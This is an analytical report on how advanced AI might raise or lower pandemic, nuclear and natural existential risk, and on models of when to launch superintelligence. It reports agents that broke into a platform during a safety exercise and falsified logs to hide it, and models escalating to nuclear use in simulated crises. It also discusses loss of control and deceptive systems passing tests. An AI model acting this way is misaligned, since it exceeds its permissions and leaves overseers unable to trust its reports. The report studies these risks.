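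OpenAI also wants defenders to have a head start. The repair of the screening software shows how this can work, since researchers found and fixed a weakness apparently before anyone had exploited it. A head start helps much less if defenders can't act until a particular pathogen appears. If they got a powerful model six months before everyone else, that would be less time than it took in 2026 to go from declaring an Ebola outbreak to testing the first vaccine made for that virus. The six months would be more useful for work that can be done in advance, such as improving screening.

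Defences that work against any pathogen seem more promising, because they don't require defenders to guess what an attacker will make. Metagenomic sequencing could detect an unknown virus, and a good respirator could keep it out of someone's lungs. A vaccine against a whole family of viruses would be less general, since an attacker could choose a different family. Respirators and air-cleaning equipment could protect people even while AI helps attackers more than vaccine makers, if governments had bought them beforehand. But governments could buy them without advanced AI, so this protection is a weak reason to build it.

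### Pandemics that could end humanity

Almost all of this evidence concerns ordinary pandemics. Vaccines that saved 8 million people from COVID would have done enormous good, but they would hardly have changed existential risk, because COVID was never likely to end humanity. Ord also estimates that the existential risk from natural pandemics in general is tiny.

The evidence of danger has the same limitation. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would kill about one person in 80,000. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought an engineered pandemic was 80 times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity as to cause extinction. Making an existing virus is also much easier than inventing one that could kill nearly everyone, so the trial of beginners is weak evidence about who could invent one.

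Some defences would be less useful against an extinction-level pathogen than against Ebola. Vaccine trials and factories depend on healthy workers, and a virus that spread widely before causing symptoms might leave too few of them. Early detection and DNA screening would matter more, because they could stop the pathogen before it reached most people. Respirators and protected shelters could also prevent extinction without covering everyone, if enough people survived with the supplies and skills to start again, but civilisation might still never recover.

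Advanced AI might do much better than the tools researchers have tested so far. It might predict a drug's effects so accurately that trials could be very short, or direct robots that build factories in weeks. But near-complete protection would also require stopping people from making pandemic pathogens. That would probably mean closely monitoring every laboratory that could make one, and whoever controlled the monitoring would have great power over everyone else.

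## Could AI lower the risk of nuclear war and natural catastrophes?

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so preventing nuclear war depends more on stopping a few governments from deciding to use them than on finding unknown attackers. AI might help by giving their leaders better information and advice. Superintelligence might also remove their reasons to fight.

The danger of nuclear war is greater than it was a few years ago. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026). China is expanding its arsenal, and France plans to do the same. But a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people without ending humanity, and Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at only about 1 in 1,000 over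 a century.

### How AI might prevent a nuclear war

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. An AI system could compare signals from satellites and radar much faster than he could, and might recognise a malfunction.

An AI system that checked warnings of nuclear attack would have to be extraordinarily accurate, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a warning system produces one serious false alarm a year, and the yearly chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000. An AI that classified 99% of false alarms and 99% of real attacks correctly would wrongly confirm a false alarm about once a century, and correctly confirm a real attack about once in a thousand years. When it confirmed an attack, the chance that missiles were really coming would be only about 9%.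 The AI would still be useful, since it would dismiss 99 out of 100 false alarms. But leaders would have to treat any alarm it confirmed as sceptically as Stanislav Petrov treated the Soviet false alarm of 1983, and a president who had heard that the system was 99% accurate might not. Engineers also have no recordings of real nuclear attacks, so they could test the system only on simulated ones.

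AI could also help governments check that others are keeping to arms treaties, for example by searching satellite images for undeclared missile sites. This would require a treaty and governments willing to let inspectors see what satellites can't, such as warheads in storage. Perry World House thinks agreements that cover AI and nuclear weapons together may be easier to reach than other agreements about AI or nuclear weapons. But they could be harder to verify, because a government can change software much more easily than it can hide a missile silo. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no one can yet verify that an advanced model won't make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

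In a crisis, an AI adviser could explain how a planned action would look to the other side. An AI mediator could learn both sides' secret minimum demands and tell them whether a deal was possible. Both governments would have to believe that the mediator didn't favour the country that built it, and its advice would have to be good. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) describes asking models, at 11 points in a real, unfolding conflict, whether it would become a global war. The models didn't make sensational predictions, which is slight evidence that current models can stay calm, but it doesn't show that they would give good advice about what to do next.

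The most ambitious hope is that superintelligence would change world politics. It might make people so rich that conquest was pointless, design defences that no missile could get through, or enforce promises between states that don't trust each other. This would end the danger only if every nuclear-armed state accepted enforcement, or if someone controlled a system powerful enough to disarm the states that refused. States might accept enforcement if they all gained from it, but they would have good reason to fear a system that could disarm them, and to act before it was ready.

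### How AI might cause one

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that some of its enemy's weapons would survive a surprise attack. AI could weaken that belief by helping a state find hidden missiles and submarines. Software that helps treaty inspectors count mobile launchers could also help a general destroy them, although the general would need to know where all of them are at the same moment.

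Suppose a country keeps four missile submarines at sea and its rival has a 50% chance of finding each one. The rival has about a 6% chance of finding all four. If AI raised the chance for each submarine to 90%, the chance of finding all four would be about 66%, or higher if one new kind of sensor worked against every submarine. A cautious government still wouldn't attack, because a single surviving submarine could destroy many cities. But the country that owned the submarines might no longer feel safe. It could build more weapons, or plan to launch as soon as it received a warning, which would make false alarms much more dangerous.

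AI could also leave leaders with less time to respond in a nuclear crisis. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports a warning from American and Chinese security experts that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. AI systems have already broken into computers without orders from any government. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide the break-in. If something similar happened to a nuclear command network, the targeted government might not believe it was an accident.

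Leaders may want to automate more of their response because they have little time to act and because automation frightens their enemies. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. A government could therefore have a sensible reason to build a system that might start a war by mistake.

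Finally, a state might fear that its rival was about to gain decisive power. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes Donald Trump saying that "whoever wins AI wins". A government that believed this might bomb its rival's data centres before the rival could finish a superintelligence, and the rival might threaten nuclear retaliation to protect them. This could happen even if superintelligence were far off or impossible, as long as leaders thought it was close.

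The better superintelligence would be at making nuclear weapons useless, the more a nuclear-armed state has to lose if its rival builds it first. The risk of war could therefore be highest just before superintelligence could provide that protection, which is a serious problem for the hope that it would end nuclear danger.

### What AI models do in simulated crises

Since 2024, researchers have tested how language models behave when they play national leaders or advise them. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. All five escalated to some extent, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

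*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared three OpenAI models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, using 80 simulated games for each version of the set-up. Depending on the model, 9 to 16 of the 21 possible actions occurred as often as they did with the human teams, but the models could also be more aggressive. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which suggests that these models would be poor at predicting what a particular leader would do.

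Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones have also escalated. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. 95% of the games involved the use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, and 76% involved threats of strategic nuclear strikes. Full strategic war broke out three times, twice because of a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a model's choice with a more extreme one. The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, though the games with deadlines also had different scenarios.

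Nuclear use was much rarer in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026). They gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the questions about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, but every model chose to use them in under 2%. When the researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases it chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others, so a president who received a nuclear recommendation could sometimes have got a non-nuclear one by asking again.

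Small changes to the instructions can greatly affect how readily a model escalates. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a game where a nuclear launch guaranteed victory and the enemy couldn't retaliate. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs in every language. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated part of Rivera's experiment with one small model. Asking the model to think about de-escalation cut its average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks.

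Elbaum and Panter conclude that it is too early to call for restrictions on using such models in national security. They are right that a tendency to escalate in one experiment needn't be permanent. But if a short instruction can make a model more peaceful, another could make it more aggressive, and not every government in a crisis will write the peaceful one.

### Why the games say little about states

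Launching a nuclear weapon to win a game isn't much like killing millions of people. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when he asked about nuclear use directly. Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial". His models argued that their opportunity might not come again, and he treats this as evidence for a theory about rising powers. But one of the models noted that the scenario had stated this.

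The models' answers also depend on which options they are given. Jensen and colleagues repeated some of their questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. The models picked it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and all 14 proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met, which the original options hadn't allowed.

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same games, so we can't tell whether human players would have been more careful. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students in four crisis exercises. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Both the models and the students chose harsher actions in the second round. The models mostly explained their choices in terms of cooperation and stability, so a reassuring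 explanation doesn't show that a recommendation is safe.

Real governments also have advisers who disagree, officers who may refuse orders, and leaders who don't want their own families to die. The experiments are a good reason not to assume that a current model would calm a crisis. They are much weaker evidence that giving leaders such a model would cause a war, and we can learn very little from them about superintelligence.

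### Promises of human control

Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China agreed on this principle in Peru in November 2024. Earlier that year, Chinese officials at talks in Switzerland had dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model, which can break into well-defended computer systems, alarmed both governments.

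At a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither arrangement includes enforcement or verification, as War on the Rocks points out. The China specialist Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share. In November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that people should be involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

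These promises allow a lot of automation. A president who has three minutes to decide, and whose only evidence of incoming missiles is an AI system's warning, still formally controls the decision. The Straits Times reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University therefore wants both countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means. An incident channel could help a leader find out that an apparent attack was an accident, but a government that had attacked deliberately could also use it to claim that the attack was an accident.

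Governments don't need advanced AI to install a hotline or keep computers out of launch decisions. If these measures work, they leave less nuclear risk for advanced AI to reduce.

### Asteroids, supervolcanoes and climate change

AI could search telescope images for dangerous asteroids and help engineers plan how to deflect them. But NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid in 2022 without superintelligence, by crashing a spacecraft into it. Nobody knows how to stop a supervolcano from erupting, but AI might improve warnings and help people grow food when ash blocks the sunlight. McAleese suggests that a superintelligence could also help people settle in space, so that civilisation would survive a disaster on Earth.

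Natural existential risk is about 1 in 10,000 per century, so waiting a year for AI adds only about 0.0001% of risk. McAleese guesses that a year of safety research would reduce the risk from AI by about 1 percentage point, which is ten thousand times as much. Even if his guess is a thousand times too high, natural hazards give us no reason to hurry. Over a million years, the same natural risk would add up to about 63%, so humanity may eventually need much better protection, but it has a long time to build it.

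By Ord's estimates, climate change is a larger existential risk than natural hazards, though still a small one. AI could help researchers find cheaper batteries or better ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air. But AI could also increase emissions if companies power their data centres with fossil fuels. Narrow AI could do much of the useful research, and governments could cut emissions now with technologies they already have.

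## When is a one-off AI risk smaller than the risk of waiting?

Natural hazards are no reason to hurry, but waiting for safer AI means living longer with nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and whatever else someone invents in the meantime. Whether the wait is worth it depends on how quickly it makes AI safer. In 2021 Binder published a very simple model of this trade-off, which Bostrom summarises in a footnote. Binder treats the launch of superintelligence as a single gamble that leaves humanity either safe for good or extinct, and assumes the only aim is to maximise the chance of success.

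### The rule

Suppose that the background hazard rate is a constant *h*. Humanity's chance of surviving until it launches the system at time *t* is then *S*(*t*) = e^(−*ht*). Let *q*(*t*) be the chance that a launch at that time ends in catastrophe. Humanity has to survive both the wait and the launch, so its overall chance of success is

*S*(*t*) × (1 − *q*(*t*)).

Another year of waiting lowers the chance of surviving until launch by a proportion of about *h*, the annual background risk, while safety research raises 1 − *q*, the chance of a safe launch. Waiting is better as long as the proportional gain in 1 − *q* is larger than *h*. For example, if a year of research raises the chance of a safe launch from 80% to 82%, a proportional gain of 2.5%, waiting is worthwhile if the background risk for that year is below about 2.5%.

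Now suppose that *q* falls at a steady proportional rate *b*. Research then lowers *q* by *bq* per year, which raises 1 − *q* by a proportion of *bq*/(1 − *q*). Waiting stops paying when this equals *h*:

*bq*/(1 − *q*) = *h*, or *q* = *h*/(*h* + *b*).

Humanity should launch when the AI risk has fallen to this threshold. If the background risk is 0.1% a year and AI risk falls at 10% a year, the threshold is about 1%. The current level of AI risk doesn't change the threshold, but it does affect how long it takes to get there.

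The table applies the formula to an AI risk that starts at 10%. The waiting times and chances of success were calculated for this report, and Binder did not publish them.

| Background risk per year | Rate at which AI risk falls per year | AI risk at which to launch | Wait | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 4.8% | 37 years | 91.8% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.0% | 23 years | 96.7% |
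| 0.1% | 30% | 0.3% | 11 years | 98.5% |
| 1% | 2% | 33% | None | 90% |
| 1% | 10% | 9.1% | 1 year | 90.05% |
| 1% | 30% | 3.2% | 4 years | 93.2% |

With a background risk of 0.1% a year, waiting 23 years raises the chance of success from 90% to 96.7%. With a background risk of 1% a year, the best wait is about one year and raises the chance of success by only 0.05 percentage points. Ord's estimates for dangers other than AI total about 8% a century, or 0.08% a year, which is much closer to the first case. A risk of 1% a year would mean a 63% chance of catastrophe within a century.

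Faster safety progress shortens the optimal wait when the background risk is 0.1% and lengthens it when the background risk is 1%. Slow progress isn't worth waiting for if other dangers are large, and very fast progress soon finishes, so it requires only a short wait. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his models, where the longest waits come from research that is fairly slow but still useful.

The launch year doesn't have to be exactly right. In the 23-year case, launching after 15 years still gives a 96.3% chance of success, and launching after 30 years gives 96.6%. Launching at once lowers the chance of success far more than either mistake.

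Choosing when to launch also doesn't require knowing exactly how large the risks are, only roughly how the two compare. If the AI risk were 1% and the background risk 0.01% a year, the best wait would again be about 23 years, although there would be less to gain by waiting. Forecasters who give low estimates for AI tend to give low estimates for other dangers too, so they could put both risks ten times lower than the pessimists do and still agree with them about when to launch.

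### Does the background risk stay constant?

Binder shows that if the background risk never falls below some minimum, humanity should eventually launch superintelligence, however dangerous it is. Without superintelligence, humanity would be certain to die out sooner or later, so any chance of avoiding extinction would be better than none.

Binder's model leaves out the possibility that, over centuries, people will get much better at preventing wars and pandemics without superintelligence. Suppose that the background risk starts at 0.1% a year and halves every 50 years. Humanity then has about a 93% chance of surviving indefinitely without superintelligence, and it should never launch a system whose risk stays at 10%. The case for eventually launching a dangerous system therefore depends on whether people could make the world safe in other ways.

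The rule can also give the wrong answer if research progresses in bursts, because it compares only the immediate gain and loss from waiting. Suppose that AI risk is 20%, the background risk is 0.1% a year, and researchers will make no progress for ten years and then halve the AI risk. Launching now gives an 80% chance of success, while launching in ten years gives 89%. The rule would still favor launching now, because waiting at first adds background risk without reducing AI risk.

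### What a year of research buys

McAleese made a similar comparison in 2022. He guessed that the AI risk was 50% at the time and that each year of research would lower it by about one percentage point. At that pace, eliminating the risk would take about 50 years.

He compared a year's progress with each kind of background risk. By Ord's estimates, natural hazards, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage together add about 0.003% existential risk a year, so a year of delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. If these were the only other dangers, he thought humanity could delay superintelligence by a thousand years without accumulating much state risk.

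Dangerous technologies that don't exist yet are a much better reason to hurry. But if their total risk of about 8% this century built up evenly, a year of delay would add about 0.08 percentage points of risk, and a year of safety research would still remove about 12 times as much.

His comparison understates the case for waiting when AI is very dangerous. He would speed AI up if each year without it added more than about one percentage point of background risk. But if AI risk is 50% and waiting a year cuts it to 49%, the chance of a safe launch rises from 50% to 51%, a proportional gain of 2%. The background risk would therefore have to be about 2% a year to cancel the benefit, because half of the background catastrophes would end a world that AI would have ended anyway.

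The weakest part of the estimate is the assumption that progress would be steady. McAleese expected progress to slow as researchers solved the easier problems first. He also expected more people to join the field, and their work to become more relevant as they learned what kind of system they would have to make safe. He guessed that these effects would roughly cancel out. But it's hard to believe that reducing the risk from 2% to 1% would take no longer than reducing it from 50% to 49%, since the last problems are probably the hardest.

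Suppose instead that each year of research removes a fiftieth of the remaining AI risk, so the first year still removes one percentage point. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the best wait becomes about 118 years instead of 50, and the chance of success falls from 95% to 85%. In both cases, waiting at first is better than building immediately.

### Which technology comes first

The risk from new technologies probably won't build up evenly. If someone invents a cheap way to make deadly self-replicating machines, most of the danger may come in the first few years. Bostrom argued in 2003 that superintelligence might protect people from such an invention if it arrived first. McAleese calls speeding up AI for this reason the "reordering" strategy, and says its main problem is that it gives researchers less time to make AI safe.

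An invented example compares the two effects. The AI risk again starts at 10% and falls at 10% a year, and the background risk is 0.1% a year. Another technology will arrive in ten years with a 5% chance of ending humanity, unless superintelligence already exists to prevent it. Humanity does better to launch superintelligence just before the technology arrives, when the AI risk is down to 3.7%, than to face the technology first and launch at year 23. Its chance of surviving all the risks is 95.4% if it launches early and 91.9% if it waits.

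But if the technology is only one year away, launching AI first gives just 90.9%, because AI is still so dangerous. Humanity should then face the other technology first and keep working on AI safety. The break-even point is about two and a half years. So a dangerous invention that is about to arrive is a worse reason to rush AI than one ten years away, even though it sounds more urgent.

The best option would be to postpone the other technology until after year 23, which would bring the chance of success back to 96.7%. This is an example of what Bostrom calls differential technological development, slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. McAleese prefers it to rushing AI because it leaves safety researchers more time. He accepts that it would take a great deal of international coordination, which a war or a breakdown in relations between the great powers could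 make impossible.

It may also be hard to build superintelligence without getting the other inventions first. Bostrom warns that systems slightly less capable than AGI (artificial general intelligence) could help people make deadlier bioweapons, run huge swarms of drones or start a major war. If so, hurrying towards superintelligence would bring forward some of the dangers it was supposed to prevent.

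### Does waiting make AI safer?

Time doesn't make AI safer by itself. If companies spent ten more years making their systems more capable and did no safety research, the systems would probably become more dangerous. Computer hardware would also keep getting cheaper, and McAleese worries that this would let many small groups build superintelligence, including some that couldn't afford a safety team.

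The timing of a delay may matter too. Bostrom expects moderate safety progress before AGI exists, because researchers can't yet study the system they need to make safe. Once they have it, he expects very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, fast progress for about another year and then a gradual slowdown. If he is right, a year's pause with a finished but unreleased system could improve safety much more than a year's delay beforehand. But he also thinks the world could be unusually dangerous by then, which is a reason to keep the pause short.

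*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) adds a danger that Binder's model leaves out. During a pause, researchers and their customers may still be running the most advanced existing system, which could itself cause a catastrophe. A one-month pause is then worth taking if it reduces later risk by more than the risk of running the current system for another month.

Gan applies this to a scenario based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that studies how AI might develop. In this scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything. At full speed, there is a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of it. The group thinks that limiting how much risk each company may take would reduce this to about 40%, and Gan treats those limits as a 12-month pause at the start. To fit these figures,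 a month of ordinary safety research has to remove about 8% of the danger from every later system.

If a year of delay cut AI risk from 75% to 40%, the chance of a safe outcome would rise from 25% to 60%. The delay would then be a mistake only if other dangers had more than about a 58% chance of ending humanity in that year. These figures are assumed, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe.

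A pause in this scenario can also come too late. With safety research at its usual level, pausing after about month 16 raises total risk, because the existing system is already very dangerous and most of the steps that research could have made safer have already been taken. Gan finds that a year-long pause at the start, with most computing power moved to safety research, would cut the risk from 75% to 15%. Starting later is clearly better only if research on stronger systems is more productive and half of what researchers learn early on becomes useless. With research three times as productive by the end, the best pause starts in month nine and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. Even on assumptions that favour Bostrom's view, when the pause starts matters much less than whether there is one.

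In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants to slow research, make AI companies more transparent and spread power among more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, still expects about a 15% chance of total catastrophe if governments follow the plan.

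A 15% risk after ten years of delay is far above the 1% threshold in Binder's example. Launching then could still be right if safety research had almost stopped reducing the risk. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the threshold reaches 15% when AI risk is falling at about 0.6% a year. If AI risk were still falling at 10% a year in 2040, humanity would do better to wait several more decades.

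### Can anyone tell when the risk is low enough?

Binder's rule requires people to know *q*, or at least when it reaches the threshold. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that there can be no decisive evidence about how hard it is to make AGI safe until sufficiently capable systems exist. It adds that researchers expect most current safety techniques to work only up to a certain level of capability. A technique that worked on every system so far could still fail on the first one able to end humanity.

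Testing the finished system would help a developer decide when to launch it. Bostrom models a developer who at first has no idea whether the risk is 1%, 99% or something in between. The developer keeps improving and testing the system, and each test fails with a probability equal to the current risk. In this model, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it fails, instead of choosing a date in advance. But such tests are much better at identifying terrible systems than at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one.

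They would be even less useful for confirming a risk of 1%. A system would have to pass about 300 independent tests in a row before the developer could be 95% confident that its risk was below 1%. Real tests wouldn't be independent, since a system that was deceiving its developers might pass all of them for the same reason. AI risk could therefore reach the right level without anyone knowing.

Governments would have the same problem if they promised the public a limit on the danger. Gan considers a regulator who wants to keep the risk from AI below about 5% a month without delaying it by more than a year. In the scenario, researchers would have 30 months to halve the danger of the final system almost six times. Even with all the computing power, each halving would take about three months, or 17 months in total. If safety research turned out to be only half as productive as the scenario assumes,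 no policy could meet both limits. The regulator would have to accept either more danger or a longer delay, and would have to write the rules before knowing how productive the research was.

The model also assumes that success removes all other risk. If some yearly risk remained after a successful launch, each year of waiting would add only the difference between the yearly risk before launch and the yearly risk after it, so people could justify waiting longer.

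### Governments that fear for their own survival

The best time to launch may differ for humanity and for the people who control the system. Binder points out that most governments care more about their own survival than about humanity's, and that a government can fall in many ways that humanity would survive. A government that fears a nuclear attack might put the yearly risk to itself at 1% when the risk to humanity is 0.1%. If the risk from launching AI is falling by a tenth each year, that government will launch once it reaches about 9%, although humanity should wait until it reaches 1%.

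Binder concludes that sharing a safety technique could sometimes make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose AI risk is 15%, so the frightened government is still waiting, and a new technique cuts the risk to 8%. The government now launches at once, even though an 8% risk is still far too high for humanity as a whole.

However, this is worse than keeping the technique secret only if something would otherwise have stopped the government. Without the technique, AI risk would fall to 9% by itself in about five years, and the government would launch then. The technique would have made that launch slightly safer. But if governments were going to sign a treaty within three years requiring everyone to wait until the risk fell to 1%, the technique would do harm by tempting one of them to launch before the treaty.

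Competition can make governments even less patient. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to deploy AGI, where the winner gains decisive power and the loser gets almost nothing. If one side waits, the other deploys, and any catastrophe strikes both, so the risk of catastrophe doesn't affect either side's choice. A worse catastrophe therefore only increases the number of situations in which they deploy even though deployment does more harm than good on average.

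This result depends on each side believing that the other will deploy anyway. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the rivals decide whether to race at all, and both can hold back if the expected harm from unsafe AGI is greater than the advantage of winning. So fear of a catastrophe may help prevent a race but do little to slow one already under way.

Tan's suggested remedies include sharing the winner's gains with the loser, so that coming second is less of a disaster, and making whoever deploys unsafe AGI liable for the harm to both sides. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, as Tan accepts, so the threat of liability would have to deter unsafe deployment beforehand. That threat might influence a company with shareholders, but it's hard to see who could impose liability on a nuclear-armed state.

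A rival also limits how long a careful developer can wait alone. Gan reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped. In the example where the best wait is 23 years, waiting one year raises the chance of success from 90% to about 90.9%. Waiting the full 23 years would add roughly six more percentage points, but the leader would have to persuade its rivals to wait too.

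## Would successful AI keep humanity safe for long?

Binder's rule for when to launch superintelligence assumes that a successful launch ends all other risk for good. An imperfect system might only make catastrophes rarer or prevent them for a while. How much AI risk could be justified depends on how much protection the system provides and how long it lasts.

Suppose that humanity faces a constant yearly hazard of *d*₀ without advanced AI. It will then survive for 1/*d*₀ years on average, which is 1,000 years if the hazard is 0.1%. Suppose that AI has a chance *a* of causing a catastrophe at launch, and otherwise cuts the yearly hazard to *d*₁. Average survival becomes (1 − *a*)/*d*₁, which is longer than before if

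*a* < 1 − *d*₁/*d*₀.

If AI cuts the hazard from 0.1% to 0.01%, building it increases humanity's expected survival time as long as the AI risk is below 90%. If AI cuts the hazard only to 0.09%, the AI risk has to be below 10%.

A threshold of 90% should make us suspicious of reasoning from averages. With an AI risk of 89%, average survival rises from 1,000 years to 1,100, but humanity's chance of surviving the next century falls from about 90% to 11%. Launching improves humanity's chance of surviving to a given date only if that date is more than about 2,450 years away. The average rises because a small chance of a very long future outweighs a large chance of almost no future. The threshold also depends only on the ratio between the two hazards, so it would still be 90% in a world already a hundred times safer.

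Both thresholds assume that the protection lasts for ever. They fall sharply if the hazard returns to 0.1% a year after a time:

| How long the protection lasts | Highest acceptable AI risk if the hazard falls to 0.01% | Highest acceptable AI risk if the hazard falls to 0.09% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 8% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 years | 46% | 6% |
| For ever | 90% | 10% |

Someone who accepts a large AI risk for the sake of a longer average future is therefore relying mostly on protection that AI would provide centuries from now.

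### Getting through danger faster

Technology in general may eventually make the world safe, which is one reason to expect lasting safety. Stopping progress would leave people living with any dangerous technologies that already exist, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that much of the earlier economic literature treats stagnation as perfectly safe. They conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

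In an earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) add up the hazard over all future time and call the sum cumulative risk. If the sum is *X*, humanity's chance of never suffering a human-made existential catastrophe is e^(−*X*). When the hazard depends only on the level of technology, faster progress lowers *X*, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level. For example, humanity has a 61% chance of getting through a stage with a hazard of 1% a year if the stage lasts 50 years, and a 78% chance if it lasts 25.

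A commenter on the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspected that this argument fails if the peak risk is high enough, as it might be with AGI. But if risk depends only on the level of technology, and humanity will reach the peak anyway, a higher peak strengthens the case for passing it quickly. The commenter also suggested spending more on safety without slowing growth, which could lower the peak.

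Trammell and Aschenbrenner also expect richer societies to spend more on safety. As people get richer, another holiday matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. So the hazard may first rise, as people adopt dangerous technologies, and later fall, as they give up more consumption to control them. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have found a similar pattern in models of pollution.

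In the 2024 model, this makes long-term survival possible only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer. Doubling consumption has to benefit a rich person less than a poor person. If it benefited both equally, people would keep making the world safer, but too slowly to avoid an eventual catastrophe.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a world where the risk of catastrophe is about 0.1% a year today and governments choose the best policy. Humanity then has about a 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe forever. Jumping ten years ahead in every technology at once raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. If advanced AI brought the same jump but added more than about 1.1% risk of its own, it would lower humanity's chance of survival. An AI that immediately ended all other risk could be worth up to a 35% risk of its own. The limit is no higher because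 this simulated world would probably become safe without it.

### Reasons to doubt that growth brings safety

The calculation about passing through danger quickly applies only if all technologies speed up together. AI might speed up the design of viruses more than the building of vaccine factories. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve at a fixed pace while dangerous technology accelerates, and humanity's chance of long-term survival drops to zero. Government safeguards may well improve at a fixed pace too, since laws and treaties take years to negotiate even when laboratories work faster.

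Rich countries may also spend their money badly. One participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the first version of Aschenbrenner's paper, objected that fear of being conquered can drive spending on dangerous weapons no matter how high consumption is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise accepts that a failure to coordinate could prevent the later fall in risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result, and say explicitly that the result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies.

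Trammell has since raised another doubt in an interview with the research group Epoch AI. He said that new products, such as immortality pills or wires to the brain that produce "mind-blowing joy", might be so enjoyable that people would give up less consumption for safety as they got richer. He thinks growth has mostly led people to give up more consumption for safety so far, but he also thinks he was misled by treating AI as only speeding up or slowing down humanity's progress along a fixed path.

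### When speed adds danger

Faster progress has a different effect on transition risk. If inventing each new technology carries a fixed risk, inventing the same technologies faster doesn't change the total risk, and only stopping before some of them are invented would reduce it. But if running many experiments at once is disproportionately dangerous, going faster adds risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the safest growth rate can then be finite, although it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk (2025 version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, a business newsletter, 2026).

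An invented example shows why. Humanity would reach safety after a century of progress at normal speed. Until then, people face a state risk of 0.1% a year, whatever the speed, plus a risk from new experiments that is 0.025% a year at normal speed and quadruples each time the speed doubles.

| Speed | Years until safety | Total yearly hazard | Chance of catastrophe on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 0.125% | 11.8% |
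| Double | 50 | 0.2% | 9.5% |
| Four times | 25 | 0.5% | 11.8% |
| Eight times | 12.5 | 1.7% | 19.1% |

Doubling the speed makes humanity safer, but going eight times as fast is much worse than not speeding up at all.

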